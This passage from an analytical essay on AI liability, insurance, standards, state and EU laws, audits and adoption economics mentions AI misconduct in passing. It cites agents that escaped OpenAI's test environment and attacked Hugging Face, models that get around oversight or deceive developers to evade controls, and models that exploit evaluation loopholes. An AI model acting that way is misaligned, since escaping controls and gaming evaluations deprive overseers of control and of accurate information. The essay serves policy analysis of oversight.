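The harder problem is that a catastrophe could cost far more than even a major AI developer could pay. Lawyers call a defendant that can't pay "judgment-proof". The major developers could probably pay for accidents that cost tens of billions of dollars. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reported that investors were expected to value Anthropic at more than $1 trillion.

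Suppose a catastrophe would do $10 trillion of damage, and a developer worth $1 trillion could take a $2 billion precaution that lowers its chance by 0.1 percentage points. On average, the precaution would save the public $10 billion, so it is well worth taking. But the developer's owners can lose at most $1 trillion, so it would save them only $1 billion. If they care only about money, they won't pay for it. In practice they might save even less, because the company's value would probably collapse before any court ordered it to pay, and there might be no courts if people permanently lost control of AI.

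Developers would face much the same threat of lawsuits even if every bank were reckless, because tort law does not depend on buyers' caution. This part of the pressure on them comes from the legal system, so it shouldn't count in favour of the indirect channel.

### What insurers could demand

A bank could insure itself against its AI agent's mistakes. Its insurer might then ask for limited permissions, human approval of payments and a reliable log. These conditions would make the bank safer but would apply only to the bank.

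An insurer that pays a claim can usually take over the customer's right to sue whoever caused the loss, subject to any limits the customer accepted. If the bank's contract capped the developer's liability at $1 million, an insurer that paid the bank $20 million could recover no more than $1 million from the developer. The insurer's losses would therefore put little pressure on the developer.

Insurers do have one strong reason to care about the model itself. Suppose an insurer sells $10 million of cover to each of 1,000 banks, and each bank has a 1% chance of a claim in a given year. If the claims are independent, the insurer can expect about ten a year, costing $100 million in total, and will almost never see more than 20. But if all the banks use the same model, one fault could produce 1,000 claims, costing $10 billion. The insurer can't prevent this by inspecting each bank's logins.

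An insurer could ask the developer for evidence about the model and refuse to cover agents built on models without it. An insurer with 1,000 bank clients has more influence over the developer than any one of those banks. The insurer could also exclude losses caused by agents from its policies, which is simpler but puts no pressure on the developer.

Insurers could put more direct pressure on a developer by covering its own liability, but this market still seems weak, judging by Anthropic's prospectus. According to IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic*, the company described insurance for AI risks as new and evolving, and warned that it might not get some cover on reasonable terms, or at all. CBS News quotes a further warning that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might be able to cover a catastrophic incident.

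This warning fits normal insurance practice. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* notes that insurance policies typically exclude catastrophic risks of the kind frontier developers might cause. An insurer that excludes a catastrophe has no financial reason to inspect the work that might cause it. Neither press account of the prospectus mentions an insurer that sets conditions for Anthropic's use of unreleased models.

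### When insurance reduces harm

Insurance can also make people less careful because someone else pays for their mistakes, a problem economists call moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, by Cristian Trout, asks whether an insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh the carelessness its policy encourages.

A hypothetical example shows how either result is possible. A developer has a 1% chance each year of causing an accident that would cost outsiders $20 billion. A safeguard that costs $50 million a year would lower the chance to 0.6%. This would save the public an average of $80 million a year (0.4% of $20 billion), so the developer ought to adopt it.

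| Developer's position | Yearly saving from the safeguard | Worth $50 million to the developer? |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance, able to pay $20 billion | $80 million | Yes |
| No insurance, able to pay only $5 billion | $20 million | No |
| Fully insured at a fixed premium | Nothing | No |
| Fully insured at a premium that follows the risk | $80 million | Yes |

Insurance makes the rich developer in the first row less careful if the premium is fixed, and at best leaves that developer as careful as before. It makes the poorer developer in the second row more careful if the insurer notices the safeguard and lowers the premium for it. Insurance therefore helps most where something had already weakened the developer's reasons to be careful.

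Trout finds several such weaknesses in the AI industry besides a possible inability to pay. Developers are racing for market share, and young companies with optimistic founders tend to underestimate danger. A serious accident would also damage the whole industry's reputation, so the developer responsible would bear only part of that damage. He expects insurance to do little about ordinary product accidents, because customers already punish those. It can do more about rare disasters that hurt people who aren't customers, where enterprise caution is also weakest.

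An insurer can demand more care from a developer by making it pay the first part of any loss, inspecting its work, refusing cover if it lacks certain safeguards, or rejecting a claim if it broke the policy's conditions. The insurer can also pay for safety research and lobby for stricter laws. But insurers have failed at this too. Critics cited by Trout describe insurers that charged too little to win business, or encouraged customers to complete checklists and hide information.

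Those failures are more likely when insurers cover catastrophes, because they have no past claims to learn from. If the yearly chance of a $20 billion accident is somewhere between one in 1,000 and one in 50, a premium equal to the average yearly loss could be anywhere from $20 million to $400 million. An insurer that can't tell how much a safeguard reduces the danger may reward whatever is easiest to check, such as a certificate.

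### The case for compulsory insurance

Trout thinks useful insurance for catastrophic AI risk is unlikely to appear by itself, and proposes that governments require a few major developers to insure against catastrophes, but not against routine accidents. A single specialised insurer would cover all of these developers, ideally a mutual, which is owned by the companies it insures. With no competitors, it would not have to cut its prices or relax its conditions to win business.

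A mutual would also give developers a reason to watch one another. If five developers shared losses equally, one company's $20 billion accident would cost each of the other four $4 billion. They would want to know whether its agents could escape from a test environment. As competitors, they would also want to know how it trains its models, so the insurer would need inspectors who could keep commercial secrets. METR's difficulties over what it could publish about Anthropic suggest that agreeing on the inspectors' access would take time.

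Trout would also bar developers from using a pure captive, an insurer owned by the one company it covers. The developer would then pay premiums to itself, and the inspector would answer to the company under inspection. He adds that insurance works best if the law makes the developer liable without proof of fault, or makes it the only party liable. Either rule would spare victims much of the argument over blame that Mukherjee and Chang describe.

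Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an insurer, and insurers benefit from laws that require insurance. He says the company did not fund the research, and a mutual owned by developers might bring it no business. His job there is still a good reason to look for independent support before accepting the proposal.

More basically, compulsory cover may be too small to change a rich developer's behaviour. A developer worth $1 trillion would already bear the full cost of a $20 billion accident, like the company in the first row of the table. A policy would have to pay out trillions to correct the developer's indifference to a $10 trillion catastrophe, and Anthropic doubts that the whole industry could cover such an incident. Smaller policies could still help if the developer is overconfident. Premiums are due every year, so executives who dismiss a distant catastrophe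 would still have to explain why the insurer charges them more than it charges their rivals.

The policy would also have to cover models that developers test or use in-house. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were not a product anyone had bought. If the law required insurance only for models on sale, the insurer would have no reason to examine OpenAI's test environment, and a developer could avoid the premium on its most capable model by keeping it in-house.

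## Voluntary standards that become law

Legislators often start with rules that companies already follow voluntarily. If cautious buyers made a safety standard common, a legislature might later require every developer to follow it, including developers those buyers don't influence. A law can also cover models that a developer never sells, which a bank's contract or insurance policy rarely does.

Legislators had two sets of voluntary rules to choose from: general standards for managing AI risk, which buyers can ask any supplier to follow, and the safety frameworks that frontier developers have published for themselves since 2023. A cautious buyer, such as a bank, can influence the law this way only if legislators draw on the general standards or the two sets of rules merge.

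### Standards that buyers can ask for

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It is a voluntary guide built around four activities, which NIST calls govern, map, measure and manage. A bank applying it to an invoice agent would put someone in charge of the agent, list the ways it could cause harm, measure how often it accepts fake account details, and decide whether the approval queue is enough protection. NIST doesn't certify companies that follow the framework.

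Companies can get a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, an international management-system standard published in December 2023. The certificate covers a company's procedures for handling risk, not the safety of its products, and the company decides which parts of its business to include. An auditor reads the company's policies, then interviews staff and samples records to check whether staff follow them. The company must assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, assign responsibilities, audit itself and correct any problems it finds. It must also justify leaving out any of the standard's 38 controls. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year.

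A developer might list the risk that its agents reveal customers' data. The auditor would check that someone had assessed this risk, chosen a safeguard and reviewed whether it worked. But the auditor doesn't have to try to make an agent leak data, and the standard sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be. If the certificate covers only products on sale, the auditor has no reason to visit the research department.

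Amazon's cloud business announced an ISO 42001 certificate in November 2024, and Anthropic announced one in January 2025. Satisfying corporate buyers is a plausible reason to get certified, because a bank with hundreds of suppliers cannot inspect them all and can use a certificate to settle many of its questions at once. But these announcements don't show how many sales depended on certification. Buyers' demand did not create the standards and at most helped spread them. Congress instructed NIST to write its framework, and an international committee wrote 42001.

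### Colorado and Texas

In 2024 Colorado passed a law against discrimination by AI systems that help decide matters such as who gets a job or a loan. Companies using such systems had to take reasonable care. According to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), they could show this by maintaining a risk management programme consistent with NIST's framework. LawFuel says the programme could follow ISO 42001 instead. A bank that used AI to assess loans therefore had a legal reason to adopt one of these standards, whatever its customers wanted.

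Colorado came closest to turning the buyers' standards into law, but it repealed the law on 14 May 2026 without ever enforcing it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) attributes the change to pressure from industry, complaints that the law was too complex, and a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The state's attorney general had already agreed to hold off enforcement. The replacement, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, drops the risk management programmes and instead gives people notice, explanations and a chance of human review. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* notes that it also removes the legal defences.

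Texas still has a defence that refers to NIST. Its law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to IAPP's *Governor signs Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*. Under the Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, a company is not liable for a violation if it both discovers the violation through its own internal review and substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised framework. A company that finds the violation through testing can use the same defence without following any framework.

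The Texas law bans AI designed to encourage suicide or crime or to discriminate unlawfully, among other things. It focuses on how people use AI, not on how powerful the models are, according to Tech Policy Press' *Texas Just Created a New Model for State AI Regulation*. The NIST profile does list help with biological and chemical weapons among its risks, so a company that follows it should at least consider one route to catastrophe. But the state cannot seek a penalty for a system that nobody has deployed, and the largest penalty for a single violation is $200,000, plus daily fines if the violation continues. The law therefore gives a frontier developer little reason to restrict an unreleased model.

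### Two methods in the European Union

The EU's AI Act treats some uses of AI as high-risk, including hiring and deciding who gets credit. If a company's high-risk system follows a harmonised standard, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request, regulators presume that the company has met the legal duties the standard covers. This presumption of conformity would save a bank from having to prove from scratch that its credit-scoring tool complies.

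A 42001 certificate does not bring this presumption. The European bodies have been writing a separate quality-management standard, because the Act protects people's health, safety and rights, while 42001 is built around the organisation's own objectives. That work fell behind schedule, which was one of the Commission's reasons for proposing to delay the duties for high-risk systems. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that, under the rules in force since 27 July, those duties apply from 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

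The EU's AI Act sets broad duties for developers of general-purpose models, including frontier models, and a code of practice published in July 2025 explains how they can meet them. Independent experts drafted the code, with comments from developers and many others. Its safety and security chapter covers only the most capable models. Developers who follow this chapter write a safety framework, define levels of risk, test their models against those levels and say which risks they would not accept. Frontier safety frameworks already contained most of these elements.

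A developer can rely on the code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is ready, but the code doesn't create a presumption of conformity. Meta declined to sign it in 2025, so it has to show by other means that it meets the same duties. The code's effect on internal deployment is less certain because, as Constantin noted, Europe's rules may not cover the model that OpenAI blamed for the Hugging Face attack.

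### Laws based on developers' own frameworks

California chose a simpler method in SB 53, which the governor signed on 29 September 2025 (Governor of California, 2025). The law requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The state doesn't write the framework or set its thresholds, but it can enforce promises that a company could once have ignored. *California governor signs landmark AI safety law* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the law also protects whistleblowers.

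New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows the same pattern. In July 2026 Illinois became the third state to adopt this pattern, with SB 315. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the Illinois law closely tracks the definitions, thresholds and structure of the other two states' laws.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version one chamber passed before the final vote, for example, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The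 main duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

Unlike the Texas law, the bill covers a developer's internal use of its own models. The framework must explain how the company reviews risks before it uses a model extensively in-house, how it protects unreleased model weights, and how it deals with models that get around oversight. The developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

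The rules for reporting incidents are narrower. A developer has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, but most of the definition covers only incidents that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm. The July attack on Hugging Face apparently caused none of these. It would count only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, outside an evaluation designed to provoke such deception, and in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could reasonably argue that at least one of these conditions was not met. A developer may therefore not have to report a near miss, even if it reveals a serious problem.

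The bill also requires an independent audit each year, starting in 2028. The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, describes any important departures, and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer must give the auditor unredacted documents, but can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises. Neither may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays the auditor, but the payment cannot depend on the result.

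Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that neither California nor New York requires such an audit. It puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $3 million in revenue about every 23 minutes. Bad publicity would hurt a developer that deliberately broke its framework more than the fine would.

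### Which rules lawmakers borrowed

| Law | Voluntary rules it draws on | How they enter the law | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, 2024 act | NIST framework or ISO/IEC 42001 | Evidence of reasonable care | Repealed in May 2026 |
| Texas, HB 149 | NIST's generative AI profile or similar | Part of a defence | In force since January 2026 |
| EU, high-risk systems | European standards, partly unfinished | Presumption of conformity | Delayed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
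| EU, general-purpose models | Features of developers' frameworks | Code of practice | Code published in July 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | Developers' frameworks | Duty to publish and follow one | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Developers' frameworks | Duty to publish and follow one | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Developers' frameworks | The same duty, plus an annual audit | Takes effect in January 2027, with audits from 2028 |

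The laws aimed at catastrophic risk drew mainly on the developers' frameworks, while those that used the buyers' standards mostly concern consumer protection and harms to individuals, such as discrimination. This is strong evidence against the idea that cautious buyers helped make the laws on catastrophic risk possible.

The seven rows are weaker evidence than they appear, because New York and Illinois largely copied California, which makes the three state laws closer to one decision than three. A common cause may also explain part of the pattern. Legislators who worry about biological weapons will look for rules that mention them, and the developers' frameworks had thresholds for dangerous capabilities when 42001 did not. If buyers had insisted on a standard with such thresholds, legislators might have used it.

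Buyers had little reason to insist that standards cover catastrophic risk. A bank that asks for a certificate wants to know that its supplier protects the bank's data and corrects mistakes. Even a thorough certificate of that kind would not need to cover whether the supplier can stop an unreleased model from designing a pathogen. The externality that weakens buyers' demand for protection against catastrophes also shapes the standards they ask for.

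Cautious buyers, such as banks that ask for certificates, were probably not necessary for these laws either. The idea for frontier safety frameworks came from safety researchers and spread with help from governments. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025. They describe most risk management as still voluntary, with a few jurisdictions starting to turn some of it into law.

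### Where the two sets of rules meet

The two sets overlap in a few places. According to the official summary of existing law in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a framework under SB 53 must describe how the developer approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". Illinois uses almost the same words. NIST's framework is a national standard in the ordinary sense and ISO/IEC 42001 is an international one, so the buyers' standards can enter the catastrophe laws through this clause.

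The clause requires a developer to describe its approach, not to adopt any particular standard, but the developer must follow whatever it writes in its framework. If it promised to apply ISO/IEC 42001 to all its research because large customers like to see this, the promise would become a legal duty, and in Illinois an auditor would have to check it. If it promised only to "consider" international standards, the clause would add almost nothing.

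So buyers could use the clause to strengthen the law. They would first have to support a standard that covers internal deployment, for example with rules for stopping an evaluation when a model escapes, and then persuade developers to include it in their frameworks. 42001 requires a company to have a procedure for such problems but lets the company decide what the procedure is.

Complying with one set of rules can also satisfy another. Under the Illinois bill, the state can accept compliance with a federal law in place of its own requirements if the federal rules are at least roughly as strict and include independent audits. A separate Illinois bill would accept a developer's agreement to be bound by the EU's safety and security requirements for general-purpose models. These provisions spread rules between governments without any help from buyers, and they spare developers duplicate paperwork.

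### Who may audit a developer

The professions that check AI systems are another link between enterprise and frontier AI, because the same auditor could work for a bank's suppliers and for a frontier developer. On 9 September 2026, California's governor signed two laws about such auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405. CIO Dive, a publication for corporate technology managers, covered the laws and noted that businesses can already seek independent testing of AI.

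SB 813 requires a state agency to write criteria, by 1 January 2028, for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. The criteria must cover technical skill, conflicts of interest and independence from the company under review. The agency must align them with existing audit standards as far as practicable. It must also hold working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. People who know the buyers' standards may therefore end up writing rules with people who know the developers' frameworks.

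No company has to hire one of these organisations. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls the law a first in the nation, but the law's immediate effect is to define who counts as an expert. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This gives developers a mild reason to get an audit. It also avoids the main danger of a complete legal defence, which would protect a developer that passed an audit and then ignored an obvious problem.

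AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct an audit covered by the law without registering, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors must meet independence rules, and the public can report misconduct. Licensed accountants are conditionally exempt from some requirements because they already answer to another regulator.

Accountants may bring methods from ordinary business audits into frontier AI. They are good at finding out whether a company followed its controls, and they have long experience with clients who want to hide something. But checking that somebody approved a test is much easier than judging whether the test would reveal a scheming model. An accounting firm would need to hire people who can judge the tests, or work with an organisation that already does, such as METR.

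Other governments are considering similar bodies, and Virginia has ordered a study of the idea. DLA Piper (2026) describes a federal discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, under which the government would license organisations to audit large frontier developers. A Center for AI Standards and Innovation would issue the licences, and NIST already has a centre of that name. NIST, which produced the best-known American standard for buyers, could then also help decide who audits frontier developers.

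### Whether companies write weak standards to prevent strict laws

An industry that writes its own rules can persuade legislators that nothing more is necessary. If the law then adopts those rules, the companies have in effect regulated themselves, which is a form of regulatory capture. This can happen even when a developer is honest, because its engineers know more about the technology than legislators do and will naturally propose rules that their company can accept.

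An example with invented numbers shows why a real improvement can still do harm. Without a voluntary standard, there is a 50% chance of a strict law that would remove 10 points of risk, so the expected reduction is 5 points. A voluntary standard removes 2 points but lowers the chance of the strict law to 30%. The expected reduction becomes

0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4

The public is worse off, although the standard itself makes AI safer. The standard would have to remove about 2.9 points to make up for the lower chance of a strict law. If following the standard costs a developer $10 million and the strict law would cost another $100 million, the developer's expected cost falls from $50 million to $40 million, so it would have reason to support the standard even if it cared only about profit.

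A voluntary standard may instead make a law more likely, because it shows legislators that the requirements are practical and gives them a text to start from. If the chance of the strict law rose to 60%, the expected reduction would be 6.8 points. The size of the reduction therefore depends largely on whether the frameworks delayed strong laws or made them possible.

California's record offers some support for the capture theory. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) reports that an earlier version of SB 53 required annual independent audits, but the enacted law did not. Three other California bills on AI lost their audit requirements or failed to become law. Trade groups opposing AB 1405 argued that the AI auditing profession was "virtually non-existent" and lacked common standards. They had a point, but the profession is unlikely to grow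 much while companies aren't required to hire auditors.

SB 813 became weaker as it moved through the legislature. The June version would have created a commission to write both minimum and advanced safety standards. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven commissioners could not have the expertise to do this for every industry, and preferred established standards organisations, which bring together thousands of experts. The final law has no commission and no advanced safety standard. Instead, the state agency considers standards that others, including AI companies, have written. An early version of AB 1405 barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit, while the official summary of the final version describes a ban that applies during the audit.

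These changes consistently left more of the rule-writing to outsiders, among whom the developers have the most information and money. The order of events doesn't prove that lobbying caused the changes, and some of them may have been sensible, since seven generalists could well have written poor standards.

Events in Illinois fit the theory less well. OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported SB 315, including the audits that had been dropped from SB 53 a year earlier. In June 2026, Amodei called for regulation modelled on aviation, with compulsory outside testing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Under his proposal, the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. A company trying to avoid binding rules would be unlikely to propose this, though the developers could easily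 afford audits and may have preferred one set of rules to many.

Even under Amodei's proposal, a developer might still use a model for research after its release was blocked. Anthropic's accompanying framework would partly address this by giving evaluators access to the company's most capable models and letting them publish their disagreements with its risk reports. Someone would still need the power to act on those disagreements while the model remained in-house.

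The frameworks seem to have made some law more likely and very strict law less urgent. A duty to follow one's own framework is also limited because the developer can change the framework. The Illinois bill requires a developer that makes a material change to publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days, but the developer doesn't need permission. Under such a rule, Anthropic could still have dropped its promise to pause, as it did in February 2026, as long as it explained the change, which it did without such a law.

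### Whether certificates reward paperwork

The other common complaint is that companies respond to procedural audits by producing documents. A developer with a bad safety plan and perfect records can pass an ISO 42001 audit more easily than one with careful researchers and poor records. Buyers who treat the certificate as proof of safety may stop asking harder questions, and developers competing for those buyers will spend money on whatever the certificate requires.

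The Illinois audit shares part of this weakness, even though it comes from the developers' line of rules. A developer's framework might require it to pause internal use if a model completes 90% of the steps needed to make a biological weapon. If the model completes 85%, and the company tested it properly and filed the result, the auditor should report compliance. An expert might think 50% was already too dangerous, but the audit applies the threshold the company chose. Cooley (2026) describes the Illinois audit as part of a shift from documenting risk management to showing that it works as intended, which leaves open whether what the company intended was good enough.

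Still, an audit of whether a company did what it promised has some value. An auditor who compared OpenAI's policies with its evaluation records before the July attack might have noticed the gaps in its monitoring or the earlier escapes. The audit would have had to cover research as well as products, and an annual one could easily have come too late. Three of the models in METR's study of Anthropic finished training within about four months, so a yearly report may describe a company that has already changed a great deal.

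### The case for deeper audits

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe a better audit, in which auditors would use confidential information to check a developer's claims about safety and security and compare its practices with relevant standards. They would study the whole company, including internal deployment, computer security and how executives make safety decisions, because a model can cause harm even if the company never releases it.

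They would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by an AI system, theft of models or data, and wider social effects such as addiction to AI. The first three overlap with a bank's concerns, so a single audit could serve both the bank and the public, as long as it looked for the most dangerous versions of each problem and not just the most common ones.

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance to make clear how much an audit can prove. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. The second, the near-term goal for the leading developers, gives auditors more access and a view of the whole company. At the fourth, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible, so a company cannot yet fully prove that it is hiding nothing.

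Their plan addresses the complaint about paperwork. Auditors would choose their own tests instead of confirming the ones the company prefers. Their conclusions would expire when important facts changed, and a new release or a serious incident would trigger a fresh review. A body modelled on the regulator of American company auditors would check the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that, without high standards, audits could still turn into a "checkbox exercise".

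The Illinois bill forbids paying an auditor according to the result, but an auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. If a contract is worth $2 million a year and usually lasts five years, a harsh first report might put $8 million of later fees at risk. Brundage and colleagues want disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, and urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. Paying them from a pool funded by several developers would help, since no single company could then fire an auditor it disliked.

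Some of the 48 listed authors could gain from their own proposal. They include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which already evaluate frontier developers, and of the AI Underwriting Company and UL Solutions, a product-testing firm. Their experience also makes their advice useful, and listed authors do not necessarily endorse every claim. But the list shows that organizations serving business buyers, such as the underwriting company, which insures businesses, are already working with organizations concerned with catastrophic risk, such as METR, which studies whether models could escape control.

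Brundage and colleagues argue that the lack of rigorous audits holds back confident use of AI in high-stakes work, and that better audits would encourage investment and adoption. If so, cautious buyers would reward developers for giving auditors access, which would directly support scrutiny of internal deployment. Brundage and colleagues also recommend that governments require audits when buying AI, especially for health and defence, so that public purchasing would reward audited developers too.

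Buyers' behaviour in 2026 gives this prediction little support so far, although it is reasonable. Businesses rapidly increased their spending on OpenAI and Anthropic before either had such an audit, and few seem to have left OpenAI after the attack. Hospitals or power companies may be more hesitant than the average customer in Ramp's data, but for most office work the lack of deep audits does not seem to have been the main obstacle to adoption.

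If the prediction is right, success would have a drawback. If audits lowered the risk from each agent in use by 20% but reassured enough buyers to raise the number of agents by 30%, the total risk from those agents would rise by 4% (0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04). This calculation doesn't apply to internal deployment, whose risk doesn't depend directly on sales, but additional sales would help pay for the next model.

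For now, cautious buyers may gain more from the law than they have contributed to it. From 2028, Illinois will require developers to publish a redacted copy of each audit report within 30 days of receiving it. A bank choosing between two developers could then read what an auditor found about each company's internal controls and ask about the redactions.

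## Slow adoption as a source of warnings and learning

A cautious bank may wait for those audit reports before it lets an agent handle invoices. If many businesses wait, researchers and governments get more time to discover what is wrong with agents before much of the economy depends on them. Meanwhile, people may learn about larger dangers from small failures of the few agents already in use.

These two benefits conflict. Suppose that agents share a hidden fault, and that each business using one has a one in 1,000 chance per year of exposing it. With 1,000 businesses, the chance that somebody sees the fault within a year is 63%. With 100 businesses, the fault does a tenth of the damage, but the chance of a warning within a year falls below 10%. The first warning takes ten years on average instead of one. The extra time then helps little unless people can find the fault some other way.

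### When waiting is best

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) give the formal case for waiting in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. In their model, each sector of the economy uses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If that happens, some sectors that have already switched can't switch back. Schools, for example, might be unable to get rid of language models even after learning that the models harm students. The damage also grows with the technology's capability.

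Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster will come, but every year without one is a little good news. If the initial probability is μ₀ and a disaster, should there be one, arrives at a yearly rate λ, the probability that one is still to come after *t* quiet years is

μ(t) = μ₀e^(−λt) / (μ₀e^(−λt) + 1 − μ₀)

Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a μ₀ of 20% and a λ of 0.05, which means an average wait of 20 years. One quiet year lowers the probability from 20% to about 19%, and twenty lower it to about 8%.

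A sector should switch once the extra output it would gain now exceeds the loss it expects from getting stuck. In the illustration, a sector has a 50% chance of getting stuck, and a disaster costs between one and five times what the sector produces. The new technology starts no better than the old one and improves by 2.6% a year instead of 2%. With these numbers, the model's formula implies that no sector should switch for about the first 18 years. The share of sectors that should have switched is 3% after 20 years, 29% after 30 and 78% after 40.

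Faster progress can be a reason to adopt a new technology more slowly, because damage also grows faster and a short delay gives up little compared with such a productive future. If the technology improves by 3.8% a year, the best adoption share after 40 years is only 30%.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, companies left to themselves would adopt too fast because they count only the damage that falls on them. In one case, a sector that causes damage worth five times its output bears only about 2.2 times its output. At the slower rate of progress, 92% of sectors would have switched to the new technology after 30 years, when the best share is 29%. Buyers' caution therefore slows adoption in this model, but not nearly enough.

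Sectors may also adopt AI agents in the wrong order. A bank has a lot to lose from its own agent's mistakes, so it waits, while a company whose mistakes mostly hurt other people goes first. Acemoglu and Lensman's example is a social media platform that profits from disinformation. For catastrophic risk, a better example might be AI research, where the danger to outsiders is greatest and developers have adopted agents sooner than almost anyone. Acemoglu and Lensman propose keeping the sectors with the most potential for harm from using the technology until it looks safer, but a bank can't impose that on an AI developer.

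### When learning requires use

The case for waiting depends heavily on assuming that society learns at the same speed however few people use the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and compares it with learning by doing, in which harm is discovered only through real use. In the first of his model's two periods, a planner chooses how widely to adopt AI, and wider adoption makes any harm more likely to be discovered. In the second, the planner uses what was learned in the first.

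Suppose adopting AI everywhere brings a benefit of 10 per period. There is a 35% chance that AI is harmful, in which case it also does damage of 30. On average, adoption loses 0.5 in the first period (10 minus 35% of 30), so a planner who couldn't learn anything would not adopt it. The second period counts for 90% as much as the first.

If the planner adopts AI everywhere at once, the truth comes out. In the 65% of cases where AI is safe, the second period brings 10. In the rest, the planner abandons AI and gets nothing, provided that is possible. The total is

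−0.5 + 0.9 × 0.65 × 10 = 5.35

The planner could instead wait for one period while laboratories test the technology. If the tests find half of all real harms, waiting is worth 2.7.

| First-period choice | If adoption can be undone | If it can't |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt everywhere | 5.35 | −0.95 |
| Adopt in 46% of the economy | 2.22 | 0.89 |
| Wait for tests that find half of harms | 2.70 | 2.70 |
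| Never adopt | 0 | 0 |

When adoption is reversible, waiting beats immediate adoption only if the tests would find at least 92% of harms. When adoption is irreversible, full adoption is worse than doing nothing. The planner's best option for adopting now is then a partial trial of about 46%, and waiting beats that trial if the tests would find at least 21% of harms.

Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early adoption may help people learn, and suggest studying experiments in a few sectors. Gans accepts that irreversible adoption calls for more care from a planner who is optimistic about AI. They differ mainly over where knowledge comes from. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), written for a general audience, Gans recommends more small-scale experiments while it is still possible to limit the damage.

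The bank's use of its agent comes close to this advice. Because the agent only drafts payments and the bank logs every step, the bank can learn from mistakes and undo them. Enterprise caution therefore helps most when it leads businesses to use agents under restrictions, since a business that refuses to use them gains time but produces no evidence.

Gans says laboratory tests work best when conditions in the laboratory resemble those outside, as they do for many physical products. Tests can miss effects that depend on how people respond, such as how a social media algorithm changes behaviour once millions of people use it. Bengio and colleagues report that AI models increasingly exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go undetected until the model is in use. In the example, worse tests would strengthen the case for adopting now, at least where businesses could reverse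 the decision.

Neither model fits catastrophic risk well. Gans has job losses, misinformation and cybersecurity threats in mind, and Acemoglu and Lensman note that their way of adding up harms and benefits may not hold for threats to human existence. In both models, society survives the harm and then decides what to do. Society could not learn from a permanent loss of human control in this way, so any useful lesson would have to come from a smaller harm.

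### How fast businesses have adopted agents

Large companies have been quicker than smaller ones to move AI agents beyond trials, which *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) calls scaling. In this McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in May and June, 40% of organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion were scaling agents in at least one part of the business, up from 27% a year earlier. The share among smaller organisations stayed at about 22%. Agents had not spread far within companies, though, and no more than 12% of all respondents reported scaling them in any single business function.

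Official American figures cover every kind of AI, including simple chatbots. The share of businesses using AI rose from 17.3% in early November 2025 to 24.6% by early October 2026, according to Census Bureau survey data in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that in the winter and spring, between 20% and 23% of businesses expected to be using AI within six months. Adoption has therefore slightly exceeded what businesses expected.

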